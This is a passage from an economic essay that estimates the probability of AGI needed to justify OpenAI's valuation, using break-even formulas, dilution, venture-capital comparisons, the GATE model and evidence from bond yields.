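The left side is the value she can expect to own at the end. The right side is what her money would have become if it had earned her required return. Dividing both sides by s gives the expected future value that OpenAI needs, which we can call M:

M = P × (1 + r)^T / s

The break-even probability is then

p = (M − N) / (A − N)

Suppose OpenAI is priced at $1 trillion, an investor requires a return of 10% a year for ten years, and dilution leaves her with 70% of her original stake. At that rate, $1 trillion grows to about $2.6 trillion. To make up for the dilution, the company's expected value after ten years must be $2.6 trillion divided by 0.7, or about $3.7 trillion.

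If OpenAI would be worth $1 trillion without AGI and $30 trillion with it, the break-even probability is 2.7/29, or about 9%. If it would be worth $100 trillion with AGI, the figure drops to about 3%.

OpenAI's latest actual valuation is $1.25 trillion, from a November 2026 funding round that included SoftBank, the investment company led by Masayoshi Son, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, according to Reuters. At that price, M is about $4.6 trillion, and the break-even probability is 13% for a $30 trillion payoff and 4% for a $100 trillion one.

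| OpenAI's value with AGI | Break-even at a price of $1 trillion | Break-even at $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | 68% | 91% |
| $10 trillion | 30% | 40% |
| $30 trillion | 9% | 13% |
| $100 trillion | 3% | 4% |
| $300 trillion | 0.9% | 1.2% |

Raising the price by a quarter raises the break-even probability by about a third, while raising the assumed payoff, A, from $10 trillion to $100 trillion cuts it to an eleventh. The guess about A matters far more than whether OpenAI is worth $1 trillion or $1.5 trillion, which investors argue about a lot. A is also the number they know least about.

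One way to judge A is by the profit it would require. If investors pay 20 times yearly profit, a company worth $30 trillion has to make a profit of $1.5 trillion a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the pay of all the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year, so OpenAI's profit would have to equal 3% of that. A value of $100 trillion would require 10%, and $300 trillion would require 30%. The $30 trillion case is plausible for a company that sells a good substitute for much human work and keeps some pricing power, but the $300 trillion case requires something close to a monopoly on labour.

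### What else changes the answer

The other estimates matter too. The next table shows the effect of changing one at a time, starting from a price of $1.25 trillion and a payoff of $30 trillion.

| Assumption changed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| OpenAI is worth nothing without AGI | 15% |
| OpenAI is worth $3 trillion without AGI | 6% |
| The investor requires 5% a year | 7% |
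| The investor requires 20% a year | 35% |
| The payoff takes 20 years | 38% |
| Only 23% of the stake is left after dilution | 45% |

If she expects AGI ten years later, the probability she needs triples. Heavy dilution also triples it. The 23% in the last row is what she would have left if OpenAI kept issuing shares at the pace of the past year.

If OpenAI would be worth more than $4.6 trillion without AGI, the shares are a good purchase even if p is zero. At 20 times profit, OpenAI would have to make a profit of about $230 billion a year, more than six times the revenue it expects for 2026. That isn't impossible, but an investor who expects it is betting on software and doesn't need the wager to justify buying the shares.

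In the basic case, her stake grows to about 17 times what she paid if the AGI payoff arrives, and shrinks to 56% if it doesn't. At a 13% chance of success, she will probably lose nearly half her money over ten years, before counting the interest she could have earned. At that probability she only breaks even on average with the alternative that pays 10%, so she needs a higher one to have a reason to prefer OpenAI. She also needs the Kelly rule or a similar rule to decide how much to stake.

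The basic case has only two outcomes, but OpenAI could end up worth anything from nothing to more than $100 trillion. With more outcomes, she still multiplies each value by its probability, adds the results, and checks whether the total reaches $4.6 trillion.

### Venture capital and the price of a winner

Defenders of the investment can point out that venture capitalists routinely accept odds like these. They expect most of their companies to fail and a few to make up for the losses. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 start-ups. Nineteen of them (95%) return nothing, and one returns 50 times the money. The fund has turned $200 million into $500 million, which over ten years is a return of just under 10% a year.

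This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a 5% chance of success makes an investment foolish, but it works because start-ups are cheap. If the fund buys into a company valued at $1 billion and keeps 70% of its stake after dilution, a 50-fold return requires the company to reach about $71 billion. Plenty of companies are worth that much. With the same dilution, a 50-fold return on OpenAI from $1.25 trillion requires a value of about $89 trillion, and no company has come anywhere near that.

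The fund also needs many bets that don't all fail together. An investor can't invest in 20 companies like OpenAI because only a handful exist, and those depend on the same chips, similar methods and the same demand for AI. If AGI takes until 2060, most of them will disappoint their shareholders at the same time.

### Funding in stages

Venture capitalists also pay in stages, which lets them stop after bad news. This can make a project worth starting even if funding it all up front would be a bad bet. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and has a 15% chance of returning $500 billion. The expected return is $75 billion, so paying the whole cost up front would lose $25 billion on average.

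Suppose the investor can instead pay $20 billion this year and decide next year whether to pay the other $80 billion. The first stage has a 30% chance of bringing good news, which raises the chance of success to 50%, and a 70% chance of bringing bad news, which reduces it to zero. The overall chance of success is still 15%. After good news, she pays $80 billion for an expected return of $250 billion, an expected gain of $170 billion. After bad news, she stops. The expected value of the whole plan is (0.3 × 170) − 20 = $31 billion, compared with a loss of $25 billion if she had to commit the full amount at the start. The difference of $56 billion is the average amount she saves by not paying for the second stage after bad news.

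OpenAI's funding has some of this flexibility. The $11 billion that arrived in November was part of a round, and Deutscher reported that investors might add up to $9 billion. They have since been slow to add more, which shows that they can hold back.

Using this to defend a purchase today has two problems. First, the investor in the example keeps the right to fund the second stage at a price fixed in advance, and someone who buys ordinary OpenAI shares has no such right. After good news the next shares cost more, as they did between March 2026, when the company raised money at $852 billion, and November. Second, the option to stop is most valuable to people who haven't invested yet, and it can give them a reason to wait. Someone who has already invested can decline to buy more after bad news, but she still owns her earlier shares.

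OpenAI also can't stop as easily as its investors can. If new funding stops, the company may have to break its chip and data-centre contracts or pay for capacity it can't use. The first-stage investors then lose more than they would if the project could close without these obligations.

### Revenue and the value without AGI

OpenAI's present revenue gives defenders a better argument, because it supports N without requiring any forecast of AGI. Annualised revenue, meaning the latest month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year, grew by more than 70% during the third quarter of 2026, and the corresponding figure for business customers doubled, as the company told the Financial Times in a statement cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*. It ended the quarter at about $50 billion. (Deutscher describes a 77% rise as growth over a full year, but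 that would put annualised revenue at $28 billion in September 2025, and OpenAI took in only $13 billion in the whole of 2025.)

This growth has been uneven. Deutscher reports that, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, it slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up after the company launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Projecting the spring's growth over ten years would have given a very different value from projecting the summer's.

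At $1.25 trillion, buyers are paying 25 times annualised revenue, which is expensive but not absurd for a company growing this fast. Suppose that by 2036 OpenAI has $500 billion in revenue, keeps a fifth of it as profit, and is worth 20 times that profit. N is then $2 trillion instead of $1 trillion, and the break-even probability for a $30 trillion payoff falls from 13% to about 9%. The profit margin is the weak assumption here, since OpenAI currently spends more than it takes in.

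### GATE and the difference between social and private returns

The most ambitious finite calculation on the defenders' side is *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The model has three linked parts. Investment in chips and research increases computing power, which lets AI do a growing share of human tasks. This automation raises output, and some of that output pays for more chips and research.

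Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, report that in its default version the best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. The $500 billion Stargate data-centre project, which OpenAI announced that year, is 2% of that amount. They reason that full automation could produce work now worth about $50 trillion a year, so getting it even slightly sooner justifies an enormous cost.

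The $25 trillion figure deserves doubt, though if it were right, critics who call the spending a bubble would be badly wrong. The same default version of the model also predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI warns in its guide to the model that the results are not its forecasts and that the model is more useful for broad patterns than for exact quantities.

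Even if the numbers were correct, GATE's results could still mislead an investor, because it calculates what a benevolent planner would do to maximise a typical person's consumption, regardless of who gets the money. Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion and produces services worth $150 billion to customers, but competition lowers the price they pay to $90 billion. Society as a whole gains $50 billion, but the data centre's owner loses $10 billion. The planner would therefore build a data centre that a shareholder should refuse to fund.

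*GATE* includes an optional adjustment for part of this gap. A company that discovers a better algorithm or chip design can't keep all the benefits, because others learn from the discovery. The adjustment divides the perceived effect of research spending by a number, the "R&D wedge", so that a wedge of 10 makes $10 billion of research look as productive as $1 billion. Potlogea and Ho found that a wedge of 10 barely changed the initial investment, perhaps because it applies to research and not to buying chips.

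They then added a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks. Together, the two changes reduced the best level of investment from 24% of world output to around 15%, which is still about $16 trillion. So the model still supports more investment by society as a whole, even under fairly pessimistic assumptions.

The wedge doesn't measure how customers and AI companies divide the gains from finished products, though. *GATE* deliberately takes no position on how competitive the markets for AI will be. It suggests that its planner's choices may be a reasonable forecast if the important markets are competitive, but competition also prevents companies from earning unusually high profits. An investor who accepts everything in the model therefore still can't estimate A, because *GATE* doesn't address how much of the $50 trillion OpenAI will keep.

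### Cahn's criticism, a year later

David Cahn reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2025. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, he wrote that "nothing short of AGI will be enough" to justify the investments companies were proposing for the next decade. People were talking about building data centres using 100 or even 250 gigawatts. Microsoft and Amazon seemed to him to be concentrating on selling existing AI, while Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave were borrowing for a second wave of construction that made sense only if AGI arrived.

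Cahn imagined two probabilities of AGI, one implied by spending on data centres and one implied by scientists' views, and thought they were moving apart. The break-even formula gives a version of the spending-based probability for a single company, but it also shows that a price or a budget doesn't identify one probability. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation fits a 13% chance of a $30 trillion payoff, a 4% chance of a $100 trillion payoff, or a very profitable software business without AGI.

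Some of the evidence in his 2025 essay is out of date. He wrote that progress in new models had tapered off, but METR has since found that AI can handle much longer software tasks. He put ChatGPT's annualised revenue at a little over $12 billion and Anthropic's at more than $5 billion. OpenAI's alone is now about $50 billion.

The spending plans have grown too. In a July 2026 presentation, OpenAI projected spending about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. If revenue meets the company's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 and then rises evenly to the $350 billion it expects in 2030, it would total about $945 billion over the five years. The planned spending would take about nine-tenths of that, although partners will pay some of the construction costs and much of the equipment will still be earning money after 2030.

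On these projections, OpenAI needs revenue to grow sevenfold from its September rate and then keep growing while spending slows. That requires far more than continued success at the present scale, but it doesn't strictly require AGI, so Cahn's claim looks too strong for OpenAI.

Cahn also argued that the rush could make AGI less likely over the next ten to twenty years. AI companies hire researchers out of PhD programmes, reward work that produces results within three years, and put most of their money into one approach. If AGI needs a different scientific idea, fewer people will be looking for it. More spending could therefore lower p in the formula. Recent progress in AI is evidence against this worry but doesn't refute it, since a method can improve quickly for years and still stop improving before it reaches AGI.

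A reader who replied to Cahn's essay thought that AI agents could justify the spending without AGI. He assumed they would save 1% of the world's $55 trillion wage bill and raise its $110 trillion output by 3%. Together these gains come to about $3.9 trillion a year, though he calculated $3.6 trillion. The estimate is modest, but it is a gain to the whole economy. If AI companies collected a tenth of it, their combined revenue would be about $390 billion a year, and OpenAI alone expects $350 billion in 2030.

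### The funding gap

Critics often compare OpenAI's financing needs with its size, sometimes wrongly. In the comments on an essay by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of large language models, one reader asked how OpenAI could be worth $840 billion when the entire AI market was forecast at $347 billion. The first figure is a price for all of OpenAI's future profits and the second is presumably one year's sales, so the first can be larger, just as a house usually costs much more than a year's rent.

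Another reader there expected OpenAI to get through 2026 on investors' money and face its "moment of truth" in 2027. That date now looks early, since the company's cash should last through 2027 even if the current round falls short. A shortfall would, however, leave it much weaker by the end of 2028.

If OpenAI's projected five-year shortfall of $278 billion grew by 80%, as its forecast for 2026 cash burn did between February and December, it would reach about $500 billion. Covering that with new shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion would leave existing shareholders with about 71% of the company. The 70% in the break-even calculation therefore already allows for a large overrun, but not for one combined with a falling share price or large grants of stock to staff.

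OpenAI could borrow instead, and Radar Digital reports that the company is keeping this option open. Debt doesn't dilute shareholders, but lenders get paid first. This hardly matters if AGI is profitable, but if it isn't, interest and repayments come out of N and leave shareholders worse off.

The gap also affects the choice between companies. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about $13.5 billion at OpenAI. Anthropic's figure comes from its prospectus and OpenAI's from press reports. If Anthropic's shareholders keep 90% of their stake over ten years because the company needs less new money, and both companies have the same A and N, Anthropic's break-even probability for a $30 trillion payoff is about 11% at the $1.5 trillion valuation at which it went public. That is lower than OpenAI's 13%, even though Anthropic's valuation is higher.

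### What a guaranteed return would reveal

Investors' contracts can be evidence of what the investors believe. According to *Seventeen Point Five*, a blog post published anonymously in 2026 under the name extrasmall0, OpenAI was reportedly offering private equity firms a guaranteed return of 17.5% a year. The post doesn't name the original report or give the deal's terms, so the figure is not solid evidence. The argument built on it is still worth checking because it would apply to any deal of this kind.

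The post argues that the guarantee is inconsistent with OpenAI's claims about AGI. If the payoff is practically unbounded, no rational investor would choose a fixed return over shares. But if 17.5% is the right price, the probability of an AGI-sized payoff must be close to zero.

Under the break-even formula, even a substantial chance of a huge payoff may not justify buying the shares. At the guaranteed 17.5% a year, $1 becomes about $5 in ten years. At a price of $1.25 trillion and with the other assumptions unchanged, the shares have the same expected return as the guarantee if the chance of a $30 trillion payoff is about 27%. An investor who trusts the guarantee completely and cares only about expected value should therefore choose it over the shares if she thinks the chance is 20%. If she dislikes risk, she might choose it even if she thinks the chance is 40%.

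A guarantee from a company that burns $45 billion a year isn't completely safe either. The firms would presumably want 17.5% partly because OpenAI might fail to pay. OpenAI might make such an offer because management expects its shares to return more than 17.5% a year and would rather not give them away, or because not enough people wanted the shares, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

A deal like this would count against the unlimited version of the wager, because someone who believed that any chance of AGI outweighs every finite sum would never accept a fixed return in place of ownership.

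### What interest rates reveal

The blog post also claims that 17.5% would be the ordinary risk-free rate in an economy with AGI. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) makes a careful argument of this kind. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today and some reason to borrow, while those who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save for afterwards. Both expectations make lenders scarcer, so real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise.

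In the simplest model of this, the real interest rate is roughly

impatience + (γ × growth) + yearly risk of extinction

where γ, as in Jones's models, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With impatience at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If growth rises to 30%, the threshold that Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, the rate is 31%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add another five percentage points.

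They checked the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. Long-term rates were higher when expected growth was higher. They prefer bonds to shares as a measure of what markets expect, because AGI could push share prices up or down. It could increase profits, but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, and an AI catastrophe would make shares worthless.

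In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

Rates have since risen. In mid-July 2026 the real yield on 30-year inflation-linked US government bonds was 3.05%, the highest since the government reintroduced them in 2010, according to Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields Boring But Valuable* (2026). AI may have little to do with this. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to big jumps after President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs and after the start of the war between the United States and Iran.

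A rough calculation shows how much a belief in AGI should move these yields. Suppose a bond makes a single payment at maturity and would yield 1% a year if nobody expected AGI. Suppose the payment would be worthless to its owner after an extreme outcome, because she would be dead or so rich that extra money made no difference. If the chance of such an outcome is 25%, buyers will pay only 75% of what they would otherwise pay, which raises the yield.

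| Chance of an extreme outcome before repayment | Yield on a 10-year bond | Yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 13% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| 25% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 8.2% | 3.4% |

The US government sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.50% at the end of July 2026. In this simple model, that yield is far too low if investors see a 50% chance of an extreme outcome within ten years, but not if they see a 13% chance, which is OpenAI's break-even probability for a $30 trillion payoff. An AGI that made OpenAI worth $30 trillion should also move yields less, because it would be much less extreme than the end of scarcity or of humanity. Bond prices are therefore evidence against confident predictions of a transformed world by 2036, but they don't show that OpenAI's shares are overpriced.

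### Why yields might fall instead

Bond markets' response to AI news doesn't fit the original argument well. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if good news about AI raised expected growth.

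The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The result held when the paper left out any one, two or three releases, and when it controlled for other economic news. But thirty dates is a small sample in a market that also reacts to wars, elections and central banks.

On a standard model, the typical release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be strange for better AI to do either. Andrews and Farboodi think the movements suggest that investors take transformative AI seriously, but that the data aren't enough to determine what investors expect it to do.

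One explanation is that AI might improve the US government's finances. Faster growth would bring in more tax and make the national debt easier to repay, so lenders would accept a lower yield. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* makes this case and describes buying government bonds as a bet on growth.

Another explanation is that the gains from AGI may be shared unevenly. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls almost to zero. The paper's model allows for differences between people. If the owners of AI shares get most of the gains and everyone else fears for their wages, many people could want to put their savings in safe bonds. In Maresca (2025), by contrast, households compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, and interest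 rates rise well ahead of it. Because plausible models predict both higher and lower rates, the bond market is a much less reliable guide to AGI than it seemed in 2023.

These models affect the break-even calculation through r, the return investors require. In the paper with falling rates, the equity premium (the extra return that shares offer over safe bonds) rises from 6% to more than 20%. If OpenAI's shareholders required 20% a year, they would need a 35% chance of the $30 trillion payoff to break even, instead of 13%.

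AI shares might be an exception, because they could pay out just when AI has taken their owner's income. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), an economics paper that AI agents generated apart from its preface, models investors who pay extra for AI shares as this kind of insurance. Someone who accepts a return of 5% a year for that reason breaks even on OpenAI at about 7%. A high share price might then reflect how much people fear AGI rather than how likely they think OpenAI is to profit from it.
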